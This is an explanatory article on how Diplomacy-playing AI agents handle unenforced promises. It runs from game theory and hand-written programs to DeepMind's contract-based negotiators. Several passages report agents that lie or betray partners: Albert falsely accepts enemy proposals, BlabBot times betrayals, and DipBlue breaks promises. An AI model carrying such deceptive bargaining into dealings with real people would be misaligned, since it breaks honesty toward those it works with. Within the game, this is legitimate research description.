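# Promises, broken deals and punishment among AI agents that play Diplomacy

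## Why do Diplomacy players need promises that nobody enforces?

Diplomacy, designed by Allan Calhamer in 1954, is a board game for seven players about the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Chance plays no part once the players have drawn lots for their countries. Players spend most of the game talking, because before each turn they bargain in private over whose pieces will help whose. Each player is then free to break any agreement.

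Computer scientists have written programs that play Diplomacy since the 1980s, and the more recent ones negotiate. The AI company DeepMind built agents that exchange formal proposals, and Meta built Cicero, which writes ordinary messages to human players. General-purpose language models now play as well. All of them face the same problem as human players, which is that nobody enforces promises, so players need some other reason to keep or believe them.

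### The rules

The current rulebook is Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). The seven powers are England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey. The board divides Europe into provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each center sustains one army or fleet for the power that owns it, and a power that owns 18 centers wins outright. Every power starts with three centers except Russia, which has four, so twelve have no owner at first. Even a power that took all twelve would hold only 15 or 16, so every outright winner has to take centers from other players.

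Many games end without such a winner. The survivors can agree to share a draw equally, or the players can set a limit on turns or hours, after which whoever has the most centers wins. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Cicero, describes a version with different scoring, in which each player's score at the turn limit depends on the number of centers it controls.

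Each turn represents half a year, Spring or Fall, and begins with negotiation, which lasts thirty minutes on the first turn and fifteen on later ones. Players may say anything to each other and may leave the room to talk privately. They may also put agreements in writing, but the rules don't bind them to anything they say or write. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. A player captures a center by having a unit there at the end of a Fall turn. Players then add or remove units to match their number of centers, without further discussion.

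All units have the same strength and a province holds only one, so a lone unit cannot push out another lone unit. It needs support, which is an order for a second unit to give up its own move and add its strength to the first unit's move or defence. The two units may belong to different players, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that much of the negotiation in Diplomacy is about this kind of support. A power starts with three units and has neighbours on several sides, so it rarely has enough units of its own to spare.

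### A promise on the board

Suppose it is a Fall turn. Germany has an army in Munich, a supply center, and Austria has an army next door in Bohemia. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Munich and Vienna, an empty Austrian supply center. Austria wants Munich, and Italy has promised to help. Germany orders its army to hold and Austria orders its army to move to Munich, so the outcome depends on what Italy orders.

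| Italy's order to the army in Tyrolia | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold | One unit attacks one unit, and nothing moves |
| Support the Austrian move to Munich | Two against one: the German army has to leave, and Austria gains Munich |
| Move to Vienna | The Austrian attack fails, and Italy takes Vienna |

In the last case, Austria's attack fails and Italy takes Vienna, an Austrian home center. Italy may now build a unit, while Austria has to remove one. Austria left Vienna undefended because it believed Italy's promise. If it had distrusted Italy, it could have ordered its army back to Vienna. Two equal units that move to the same province block each other, so Vienna would have stayed empty and under Austrian control. Austria also couldn't wait to see whether Italy supported its attack before committing its army, because both players write their orders without seeing the other's.

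Italy cannot hide the breach, because every player learns that it ordered its army to Vienna. Players can also tell a broken promise from bad luck. Suppose Italy had ordered the support, but a French army attacked Tyrolia from Piedmont on the same turn. The attack would cut the support even if it failed to dislodge the Italian army, and Austria's move would fail just as it does when Italy merely holds. Austria could still see from the orders that Italy had kept its promise.

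Players have no shared record of promises because they negotiate in private. Germany and France see an Italian army enter Vienna, but only Austria and Italy know whether Italy had offered help. Austria can tell the others, but an accusation is as easy to make as a promise, and the victim of an ordinary attack also has reason to claim betrayal. Privacy also lets a player promise one thing to one neighbour and the opposite to another, as Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* points out. Players try to find out what was said by asking each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, lists such exchanges about third parties among the main subjects of Diplomacy messages and gives "Did Turkey talk to you?" as an example.

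### Talk that costs nothing

Diplomacy players call communication "press". In press Diplomacy they converse freely, in restricted press they can send only a fixed set of formal messages, and in no-press Diplomacy they cannot communicate. Researchers devised the restricted format for computer programs. In the DeepMind study *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) stress that press and no-press are the same game apart from the communication. The legal moves are identical, and talk matters only if it leads a player to choose a different move.

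An agreement is binding if the parties cannot break it and non-binding if they can. The ordinary rules of Diplomacy allow only non-binding agreements. A software designer can choose either kind, because a program can remove the moves that a deal forbids from an agent's options once the agent has agreed to it. That would solve Austria's problem, since Italy could no longer order its army to Vienna.

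Promises that nobody enforces are a form of what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines the term as messages that are non-binding, can't be verified and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Such messages can still matter, because they may change what the listener believes and does, which in turn affects payoffs. In Farrell and Rabin's account, whether a stated plan deserves belief depends on two properties. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to carry it out. In their example, two colleagues want to eat together and have several good restaurants to choose from. "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties, because the speaker gains nothing by sending the other person to the wrong place.

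Some bargains in Diplomacy are self-enforcing, meaning that each party does best to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to keep it. Suppose two powers each have an army within reach of the same two empty centers. If both armies move to the same center, they block each other and neither captures it. Once the players have agreed who takes which center, a player who switches therefore captures nothing that turn.

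Italy's promise to Austria, by contrast, is not self-signaling, because Italy wants Austria to believe it whether or not Italy plans to keep it. If Austria trusts Italy, it sends its army to Munich and leaves Vienna open, which gives Italy more reason to break the promise. Austria should therefore ignore the promise if the game is ending that evening.

### How expected retaliation can hold a deal together

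The game usually continues past that evening, and the standard model of the effect of this is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Farrell and Rabin give a version in which two partners each choose high or low effort. High effort can stand for keeping a promise and low effort for breaking it. In each cell below, the first number is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player keeps | Second player breaks |
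|---|---|---|
| First player keeps | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| First player breaks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

In a single round, a player scores one point more by breaking the deal, whatever the other player does. Breaking it gives 8 points instead of 7 if the other player keeps it, and 6 instead of 5 if the other player breaks it. So both break it and get 6, though both would have preferred 7. Talking beforehand does not help, since neither would have a reason to do as promised.

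Now suppose that after each round, the players meet again with probability *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this probability the "shadow of the future", a phrase now also used more loosely for the weight that later dealings give to a present choice. Suppose also that each player keeps its promises until the other breaks one, then breaks every promise after that. A player who always keeps its promises can expect 7 / (1 − *p*) points in total. One who breaks a promise in the first round gets 8 points in that round and 6 in every later round, for an expected total of 8 + 6*p* / (1 − *p*).

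| Chance of another round | Expected total from keeping | Expected total from breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The arithmetic behind the table is simple. Breaking gains one point now and loses one point in each later round, so it pays only if the players expect fewer than one later round on average, which is to say if *p* is below one half. Above that, the agreement enforces itself. The threat is also believable, because against a partner who now breaks every promise the best reply is to do the same, and carrying out the punishment costs the punisher nothing extra. (A last round that both players can foresee spoils the argument, since nothing can follow a breach there.)

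In this sense, promises can hold without an enforcer. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, used this same repeated game to study cooperation "without central authority". *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) added a computer tournament and found that cooperation based on reciprocity can take hold in an uncooperative population and then resist invasion by other strategies. People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the model predicts. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, had subjects play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which chance decided whether there was another round, and found that they cooperated more when another round was more likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled many such experiments and found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium, meaning that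 neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

In theory, a long future makes trust possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who break every promise forever are also in equilibrium. An offer of a long alliance is also weak evidence of the proposer's intentions. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two firms that agree to restrain their output as long as neither cheats. Even a firm that plans to cheat immediately would like its rival to accept the agreement.

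### Where Diplomacy departs from the model

In the repeated dilemma, every round has the same payoffs, and the victim of a breach can punish just as hard afterwards as before. In Diplomacy, the gain from betrayal changes from turn to turn. Vienna, for example, may be well guarded in Spring and empty in Fall. Betrayal also weakens the victim's ability to retaliate. After Italy betrays Austria, Austria is a unit weaker and Italy may be a unit stronger. A player who loses every center and unit is out of the game and can no longer punish anyone. The model treats *p* as something neither player can alter, but a betrayer in Diplomacy can shorten the shadow of the future by eliminating the victim.

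A player wins by owning 18 of the 34 centers, so two allies cannot both win. Renegade Game Studios tells new players that they need help to survive, but that a player who wants to win "must eventually stand alone". How much this strains an alliance depends on how much the players value a shared result. Allies who are content with a draw could in principle stay loyal to the end, but a player who values only outright victory will eventually need to take a center from an ally.

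Unlike a two-player game, Diplomacy also has other players who benefit from quarrels. If Austria turns its armies on Italy, they no longer face Germany, Russia or Turkey, so retaliating may lose Austria the game, a risk that doesn't exist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Italy can see this, and may reasonably hope that Austria will accept the loss. But Italy still needs partners after taking Vienna, and the other players saw it take the center while it was undefended. It's hard to say in general which effect is larger. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of agents that punish broken agreements is only near an equilibrium in Diplomacy, whereas the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium.

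### How a program estimates what a breach is worth

Diplomacy has too many possible moves for anyone to write out a payoff table. Kramár and colleagues put the number of legal actions per turn at between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>64</sup>, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. Programs instead use learned estimates of the payoffs.

A policy is a function that takes a game state and gives the probability of each action a player might choose. In these programs, the policy is a neural network. Given the position above, it might assign the Italian move to Vienna a probability of 30 percent. A program can draw likely moves from the policy for itself and for every other player.

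A value function estimates how well each player will do from a given game state, which in Diplomacy usually means each player's chance of winning. To estimate how much Italy would gain by breaking its promise, a program can compare the values for the board after Italy helps and after Italy takes Vienna.

In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games, often against copies of itself, and adjusts its networks to make actions that led to good results more likely. The networks the DeepMind team used had first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning.

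Those networks came from agents that played without press, and they have no input for promises. They give Italy the same value for holding Vienna whether Italy attacked an enemy or cheated a friend. Their values can reflect that Austria is weaker and that Italy's neighbours have a stronger rival, but a designer who wants Austria to hold a grudge over the broken promise itself has to add that separately.

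## How did Diplomacy programs negotiate before 2022, and could they break a deal?

Programmers only recently began to build Diplomacy players from networks that take no account of promises. For about thirty years before that, they wrote by hand the rules their programs used to play. Many of those programs could make promises and a few could break them, but most played badly.

### Programs with hand-written rules

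In 1982 the publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version of Diplomacy, but according to Loeb, who later wrote a Diplomacy program himself, it was mainly a game master and could barely play. Sarit Kraus and colleagues at the Hebrew University spent three years developing a far more ambitious program, Diplomat. The 1988 overview *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* describes how it makes proposals, answers those of others, and either explains its intermediate goals to potential allies or hides them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* describes how the program is organised like a government, with one module as prime minister and four others for defense, foreign affairs, headquarters and intelligence.

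Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann contrast their program, Diplomat, with an earlier system for labor disputes, stressing that their agents have no mediator and may break their promises. An agent must also consider that the other players may be forming coalitions. The three researchers report that Diplomat negotiated successfully with human partners. *DipBlue* (2015), by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, reports that Loeb's program, the Bordeaux Diplomat, kept a table of relations between the powers to work out which opponents were likely to betray it.

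Programs by different authors can negotiate only if they share a language. According to the *DAIDE* page of the Diplomacy AI - Albert website, a group of programmers started the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, in January 2002 so that their programs could compete. The *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* defines a language, based on an earlier one by Loeb, in which each level includes everything in the levels below it.

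| Level | What players can newly express |
|---|---|
| 10 | Peace, alliances against named powers, and draws |
| 20 | A particular order for a unit, or a demilitarized zone that the named powers stay out of |
| 30 | Combined deals, such as support in exchange for support |
| 40 | A long-term division of supply centers |
| 60 | Questions, and demands that imply worse relations if refused |
| 80 | Accusations of going back on one's word |
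| 90 | Agreements about specified later turns |
| 100 | Conditional statements |

A proposal becomes an agreement once every power that received it has accepted. An agreed peace lasts indefinitely, while an agreed order applies to one turn. A player can leave an agreement openly, by making a conflicting one or by announcing that it no longer holds. The player can also say nothing and submit different orders. DAIDE's server checks whether orders are legal and can reject one if, for example, two provinces aren't adjacent, but it has no code for rejecting an order that breaks an agreement.

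At level 80, a victim can cite the old message and ask the sender to explain its moves. The sender can admit the breach without explaining it, deny having sent the message, deny any conflict, or apologize. Programs of the time seem to have been unable to hold these exchanges. Ferreira and colleagues call Albert, by Jason van Hal, the best DAIDE program by far and the only one they knew of that negotiated even at level 30.

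Albert could still respond to a breach without discussing it. According to *Coding Press*, a set of programming notes on Albert last revised in 2013, Albert treats it as an act of war if a power at peace with it moves into a province containing one of Albert's units or centers, or supports another unit's move there. Albert then cancels all other agreements. Entering a demilitarized zone has the same result. An alliance requires no particular action, so a power that contributes nothing to it does not breach it.

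Albert could also lie. It began each game with a random predisposition to deceit. When an enemy proposed something Albert would honestly have rejected, it used this predisposition and another random number to decide whether to falsely accept. It answered allies and neutral powers honestly, and it never made deceitful proposals. Nothing in the notes indicates that Albert considered what it would gain by lying.

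Other programmers tried to predict betrayals. BlabBot, by John Newbury, offered peace to everyone and then turned on its partners one at a time, usually starting with the strongest. It kept a matrix of how much it and each opponent threatened each other, and used this to time its own betrayals and predict those of others. Diplominator borrowed its method from banks. It estimated whether a power was creditworthy, for instance from how often the power had attacked when it had the chance (Tan, 2019, *Agent Madoff*). It also stopped helping powers that had not returned earlier help. Such a credit limit caps the loss from a bad partner in advance, whereas Albert's rule takes effect only after the damage is done.

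### DipBlue's trust scores

DipBlue could propose peace, an alliance against a common enemy, or an order for another player's unit. It gave each opponent a trust ratio that started at 1. The ratio fell when the opponent attacked or betrayed DipBlue, and rose when the opponent kept an agreement or left DipBlue alone despite being nearby. An attack by a trusted ally lowered the ratio more than the same attack by a known enemy.

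These ratios also affected whether DipBlue kept its own promises. DipBlue scored the possible orders for each unit, lowering the scores of attacks on players it trusted and raising the scores of attacks on players it distrusted. It also rated its existing deals by its current trust in the partner. If that trust had fallen since DipBlue made a promise, the promised order could score too low to carry out. DipBlue would then break the promise without having calculated the effect on its reputation.

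Ferreira and colleagues ran 70 games with each of nine line-ups of programs and compared average finishing positions, where first is best and fourth is average. Most of the opponents were copies of DumbBot, a simple program that does not negotiate. Against six DumbBots, a version of DipBlue without negotiation or trust scores finished at 4.3 on average. The full DipBlue, which had nobody to negotiate with, did worse, at 4.63. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that DipBlue became too aggressive toward neighbours who attacked it because it lowered its trust in them.

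Of all the line-ups tested, DipBlue did best alongside Naive, a version that could negotiate but could not notice broken agreements. DipBlue betrayed Naive without consequences, and Naive finished lower than the version that never negotiated. When two full DipBlues played together, both beat the non-negotiating version's average, but did worse than DipBlue had alongside Naive.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a betrayer does worse if its victim can detect the betrayal. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of detection, because the second DipBlue could also betray the first. The sample is also small, given how much the results depended on which country a program drew. The programs won 44.5 percent of their games with the most successful country and 0.36 percent with the least successful.

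### A competition without broken promises

In 2017 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest for negotiation software, added a Diplomacy league. It used BANDANA, a framework in which a deal could contain two kinds of promise: order commitments, which specified an order for a given season and year, and demilitarized zones. Entrants wrote only the player's negotiating part. The moves came from the tactical module of D-Brane, an existing Diplomacy program by Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra. This module always obeyed the deals the negotiator had made.

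Deals in this league were therefore binding, so an agent never had to decide whether to trust a partner, keep its word or punish a breach. But there were an enormous number of possible deals, and the agent still had to find one that helped it and that the other side would accept.

Enforcement also creates a risk, because an agent cannot get out of a deal that has turned bad. Agent Madoff, Tan's 2017 entry, rejected every proposal about later turns because Tan saw no reason to be bound when the future was unpredictable.

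Agent Madoff scored each order proposed for the current turn from 0 to 1. If another power asked for support, half of the score depended on how little Madoff needed the unit for its own plans. The other half depended on the strength of the powers involved and their past behaviour toward Madoff. If a deal contained several orders, Madoff averaged their scores. It accepted deals that scored above 0.8 and rejected those below 0.4. For scores in between, it accepted with a probability equal to the score.

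Madoff scored other powers on their past behaviour, adding 5 points when a power supported it and subtracting 10 when a power attacked it. It had no broken promises to penalise in the league. When Madoff needed help, it could offer support from up to a third of its units in return.

De Jonge and the other organizers reported that no entry in the 2017 competition, or in its second edition in 2018, did significantly better than a baseline player that did not negotiate. Distrust can't explain this result, because the agents could not break their deals. The organizers also found experimental evidence that coordination matters in Diplomacy, so the agents probably missed useful deals.

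### Learned players that could not talk

Kramár and colleagues note that the hand-written programs played far worse than humans, with or without communication. The large improvement came from researchers who worked on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot communicate. In 2019 Philip Paquette and colleagues introduced DipNet, a neural network trained on more than 150,000 human games. It learned to predict the orders people gave in a position and chose its own orders the same way. DipNet beat the best earlier programs at no-press Diplomacy by a wide margin. It could order one of its units to support a neighbour's move, but it could not arrange this with the neighbour beforehand.

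A network that imitates people also learns their mistakes. In 2020 Thomas Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind published best-response policy iteration, a method for improving on imitation. They started with networks trained on human games and used a search procedure, Sampled Best Response, to find stronger moves than the networks alone would choose. They then trained the networks on games played with those moves and repeated the process. Other researchers improved no-press play with regret minimization, a different family of methods that includes Cicero's planner.

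Sampled Best Response chooses a player's orders for one turn as follows:

1. It draws a number of candidate actions for the player from a policy. Each action is a full set of orders for all of the player's units.
2. It draws several combinations of actions for the other six players from their policies.
3. It pairs every candidate with every combination, applies the rules of the game to find the resulting position, and uses the value function to estimate the player's chance of winning from there.
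4. It averages the estimates for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest average.

If the procedure draws *B* combinations of the other players' actions, and candidate *a* leads to positions *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*B*</sub>, then the score of *a* is

score(*a*) = [*V*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *V*(*s*<sub>*B*</sub>)] / *B*

where *V* is the value function for the player whose turn is being planned.

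In the earlier example of Italy's choice in Tyrolia, the procedure might draw two candidates for Italy, which differ only in the order to its army in Tyrolia, and four combinations for the other players. Austria attacks Munich in three of those combinations, and its army returns to Vienna in the fourth. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Italy's candidate | Value if Austria attacks Munich (three draws) | Value if Austria returns to Vienna (one draw) | Average |
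|---|---|---|---|
| Support the attack on Munich | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.155 |
| Move to Vienna | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.195 |

Italy moves to Vienna. With these values, it would do so whenever Austria left Vienna open in more than a quarter of the draws, so Italy only needs to estimate how likely Austria is to leave it open.

The procedure finds only an approximate best response. It can choose only from the actions it drew as candidates, and it simulates just one turn, using the value function to estimate what happens after that. If the policy's estimate of how often Austria leaves Vienna empty is wrong, Italy's choice will be worse.

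The networks have no input for promises, so nothing Italy tells Austria changes the calculation. DeepMind's 2022 negotiators still use Sampled Best Response but add formal contracts that restrict the players' actions.

Before 2022, no strong Diplomacy agent could both make a promise and decide whether to keep it. Albert, BlabBot and DipBlue could promise one thing and do another, but they played far below human level and based their deceptions on chance or rules of thumb. DeepMind's no-press agents could estimate the value of taking Vienna, but they had no way to promise Austria anything.

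## How do DeepMind's agents reach an agreement?

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind gave the company's earlier agents, which could not communicate, a way to agree in pairs on their next moves, without retraining the networks. The team calls the resulting agents Baseline Negotiators. These agents always keep their agreements, so when they play each other, the only difficulty is finding deals that both sides will accept.

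### Contracts as sets of permitted moves

A contract restricts what two players may do on the coming turn. Let *A*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of actions (full sets of orders) open to player *i*. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair *D* = (*R*<sub>*i*</sub>, *R*<sub>*j*</sub>), where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the subset of *A*<sub>*i*</sub> that player *i* may still use, and *R*<sub>*j*</sub> is the same for player *j*. A player who takes an action outside their set violates the contract.

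*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example set in France. Red agrees to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and not to move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green agrees to move its unit in Brest to Gascony. Red's permitted set contains every action that meets its two conditions, so Red can still do what it likes with its other units. A contract can be much stricter. If player *i*'s permitted set, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, contains a single action, the player has promised every order it will give that turn.

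An agent that has signed a contract needs a policy that obeys it. The program takes the network's ordinary policy π, gives every forbidden action a probability of zero, and scales up the other probabilities so that they again add up to 1. For a permitted action *a* in game state *s*, the new probability is

π<sup>*R*</sup>(*s*, *a*) = π(*s*, *a*) / (total probability that π gives to all actions in *R*)

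Suppose Italy has agreed not to enter Vienna. With invented probabilities for its army in Tyrolia, the policy changes as follows.

| Italy's order | Ordinary policy | Policy under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Vienna | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Support the Austrian attack on Munich | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The program has divided each permitted probability by 0.70, so holding is still twice as likely as supporting. In practice it does this by masking, or removing the forbidden actions just before the network's last step turns its raw scores into probabilities. Masking makes these contracts binding even though the networks have no input for promises.

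### Offers of peace

The simpler of the team's two negotiation protocols is called Mutual Proposal. In any given position, a pair of players can make only one contract, so they can't haggle over terms. Each agent decides separately for each of the other six players whether to propose their contract. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and otherwise neither is bound by it.

For Diplomacy, the team used a Peace contract. A player violates it if one of its units tries to move into a province that the partner occupies, tries to enter or hold a supply center that the partner owns, or helps another unit do any of this. The contract lasts one turn, whereas peace in the older DAIDE language lasted until somebody ended it.

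A player can make peace with several others at once, but can then take only the actions that all of its contracts permit. If Italy makes peace with Austria, it cannot enter Vienna. If it also makes peace with Germany, it cannot support Austria's attack on Munich. Peace with Austria alone would allow that support, but wouldn't require it.

To decide whether to propose peace, an agent uses Restriction Simulation Sampling, which estimates its chance of winning with and without the contract. The agent first samples possible turns, drawing each player's action from that player's ordinary policy. It works out the position each turn leads to, uses the value function to estimate its own chance of winning from there, and averages the estimates. To estimate its chance with the contract, it takes the same turns, replaces any action of its own or its partner's that would break the peace with one from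 the restricted policy, and repeats the calculation.

Here is the calculation for Italy as it considers peace with Austria, with four draws and invented values.

| What happens without a contract | Italy's chance of winning | Italy's chance under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks the other | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Austria attacks Venice | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Italy takes Vienna | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Each attacks the other | 0.10 | 0.14 |
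| Average | 0.135 | 0.145 |

Italy proposes peace, although this means giving up a chance to take Vienna. Austria makes the same calculation for itself and may reach a different answer.

Reusing the draws makes the comparison more reliable. When neither country attacks the other, the contract changes nothing, and the two estimates are exactly equal. If Italy had made new draws for the second average, chance differences in France's or Turkey's moves could have hidden the contract's effect.

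The method also uses the simplifying assumption that no other players reach an agreement that turn, though 21 pairs might when all seven players negotiate.

Once the agents have their contracts, each chooses its orders by Sampled Best Response, as the silent agents do, but considers only actions that its contracts permit. It also assumes that its partners will do only what their contracts permit. For example, if Austria knows that Italy will stay out of Vienna, it can send the army that would have guarded the city somewhere else.

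### Deals that fix every order

A peace agreement can keep Italy out of Vienna, but to get Austria into Munich, Italy has to promise a particular order. Under the second protocol, Propose-Choose, the two partners agree on a contract that specifies a single action for each of them, meaning an order for every unit.

The agents negotiate in two stages. First, each agent may propose one contract to each other player. Then each agent chooses one contract from those it proposed and those it received, up to six of each. A contract takes effect only if both parties choose it. The team relaxed this rule slightly, so that an agent may also accept either of the two contracts on offer between itself and its chosen partner. If both partners accept either contract but rank them differently, the program picks one at random.

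Each agent can therefore make at most one deal per turn, and the agents compete for partners. If Italy offers Austria a deal that mostly benefits Italy, Austria will probably choose another player's offer. Italy has to work out what Austria would accept, given what Austria could get from other players.

The agents do this with a method called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling. There are far too many possible contracts to check, since any action by one side can go with any action by the other. So Italy draws a number of candidate actions for itself and for Austria from their policies, and keeps the most promising. It ranks its own candidates by

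Italy's chance of winning + β × (*q*<sub>Italy</sub> / *q*<sub>Austria</sub>) × Austria's chance of winning

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight Austria's prospects receive, and the two *q*'s are the countries' chances of winning without a deal. Dividing one by the other puts a strong player and a weak player on the same scale. If Italy's chance without a deal is 0.14 and Austria's is 0.10, the ratio is 1.4. With β at 0.5, an action that raised Austria's chance by 0.01 would then gain 0.007 in Italy's ranking.

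Italy then pairs each of its remaining actions with each of Austria's. Ten actions each would give 100 candidate deals. To estimate what each deal is worth to both sides, Italy simulates the turn several times, with Italy and Austria acting as agreed and the other five players following their ordinary policies.

### Why the agents multiply the two gains

To compare these deals, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to bargain, given what each would have without an agreement. A solution, on this account, should meet several conditions:

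- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Removing options that they would not have chosen makes no difference.
- The units used to measure each person's satisfaction make no difference.

Nash proved that the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains.

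For the Diplomacy agents, a gain is an increase in the chance of winning over the no-deal baseline, which is what a player expects if it reaches no agreement with that partner. If a deal gives the two players chances *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, and their baselines are *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, then

score = (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)

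with any negative gain counted as zero. Suppose again that Italy's baseline is 0.14 and Austria's is 0.10, and that they have three possible deals.

| Deal | Italy's chance | Austria's chance | Italy's gain | Austria's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helps Italy | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Helps both equally | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Helps only Italy | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

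The agents choose the deal that helps Italy and Austria equally. The deal that helps only Italy has the largest total gain, but Austria has no reason to accept it, and that deal's score is zero. The other two deals both have a total gain of 0.08, and the equal split scores higher because the product of the two gains is larger when they are more even.

An uneven deal can still win if the gains are large enough. One that gave Italy 0.24 and Austria 0.125 would score 0.0025 and beat all three. Losses have to count as zero because otherwise a deal that left each country 0.04 worse off would score 0.0016, as much as the best deal in the table, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

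Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. This is nearly true of two Baseline Negotiators. They use the same networks, so Italy's estimate of Austria's gain should be close to Austria's own. The assumption would be much less accurate for a human opponent.

The 1950 paper also assumes that neither side can affect the other without its consent, which is false in Diplomacy, where Italy can attack Austria. The threat of an attack affects the bargaining by lowering Austria's baseline. Suppose Austria's chance without a deal were only 0.06, because Italy would probably take Vienna. The three products would then be 0.0036, 0.0032 and 0.0044, and the agents would choose the deal that previously helped only Italy. The rule is fair only relative to what each side could expect without a deal, so a player who can do more damage gets better terms.

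### What a player could get elsewhere

The agents first estimate the baselines by assuming that Italy and Austria each choose the action that is best for themselves and that nobody else makes a deal either. But if Italy turns Austria down, it might make a deal with France, so the agents revise their baselines. Their method is similar to the one in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2010), which studies how people divide money when each can trade with only one partner.

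In one of their examples, a player can share two dollars with one partner or one dollar with another, and neither partner has anyone else to trade with. The player does best to take the two-dollar trade, but can threaten to trade with the other partner instead. That partner would otherwise get nothing and so would accept almost any offer, which makes the player's alternative worth one dollar. The two traders split the remaining dollar equally, so the player gets $1.50 and the partner gets 50 cents. Without the other partner, the two traders would get a dollar each.

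Bayati and colleagues describe how players could reach such outcomes in steps. Each player repeatedly updates an estimate of what it could get without a particular partner:

new estimate = (1 − κ) × old estimate + κ × best current offer from anyone else

The damping factor κ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A smaller κ makes the adjustments smaller, which can stop the players from switching back and forth between partners forever.

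A Diplomacy agent runs a similar process internally, without sending any messages. In each round, it assumes that every pair of players would choose their highest-scoring deal, and it updates its estimate of what each player could get from someone else. If a deal with France would give Italy a chance of 0.20, and κ is one half, Italy's baseline with Austria would rise from 0.14 to 0.17. The scores of the three deals with Austria would become 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0, so the one that mostly helps Italy would now rank first. If France's offer stayed the same over further rounds, Italy's baseline would approach 0.20. None of the three deals would then score above zero, and Italy would do better with France. However, France's offer may change because France has alternatives too.

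According to Bayati and colleagues, their process quickly reaches a balanced outcome whenever one exists. Sometimes none exists, because under any arrangement some pair would do better by leaving their current partners for each other. The proof also assumes that partners are dividing money, which they can split however they like. Two Diplomacy players can't transfer chances of winning to each other as freely, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agents' baselines will settle.

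After updating the baselines, Italy proposes the highest-scoring deal to each potential partner. To choose among the contracts on offer, it scores them in the same way, then compares the highest-scoring deal with each partner and takes the one that gives Italy itself the best chance of winning. If no contract scores above zero, Italy takes the one that is best for itself among those that improve on its no-deal baseline with that partner. An agent can therefore make a fair offer and still end up without a deal, because its partner chose a deal with another player.

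### Do the deals help?

Kramár and colleagues tested the Baseline Negotiators in games against silent agents. They ran 10,000 games with every mix from one negotiator and six silent agents to six negotiators and one silent agent. All the agents had the same networks and used Sampled Best Response, so any difference had to come from the deals. The winrate ratio is the negotiators' average winrate divided by that of the silent agents, and the table shows the largest ratio for each protocol.

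| Protocol | What a contract does | Most deals per player per turn | Largest winrate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Proposal | Forbids attacks on the partner | 6 | 1.56 |
| Propose-Choose | Fixes every order of both partners | 1 | 2.49 |

The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, and these ratios come from games with six negotiators and only one silent agent. If shared results count as fractions of a win, the seven winrates add up to 1, so a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator won about 15.6 percent of the time and the silent agent about 6.3 percent. Under Mutual Proposal, the figures are about 15.1 and 9.7 percent. Seven equal players would each win 14.3 percent of the time, so each negotiator won only slightly more often than it would have in a game without any talk.

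Most of the effect, then, is that the player left out of the deals does badly. This isn't surprising, because one player's win is everyone else's loss. If all seven players negotiated, their average win rate would still be 14.3 percent.

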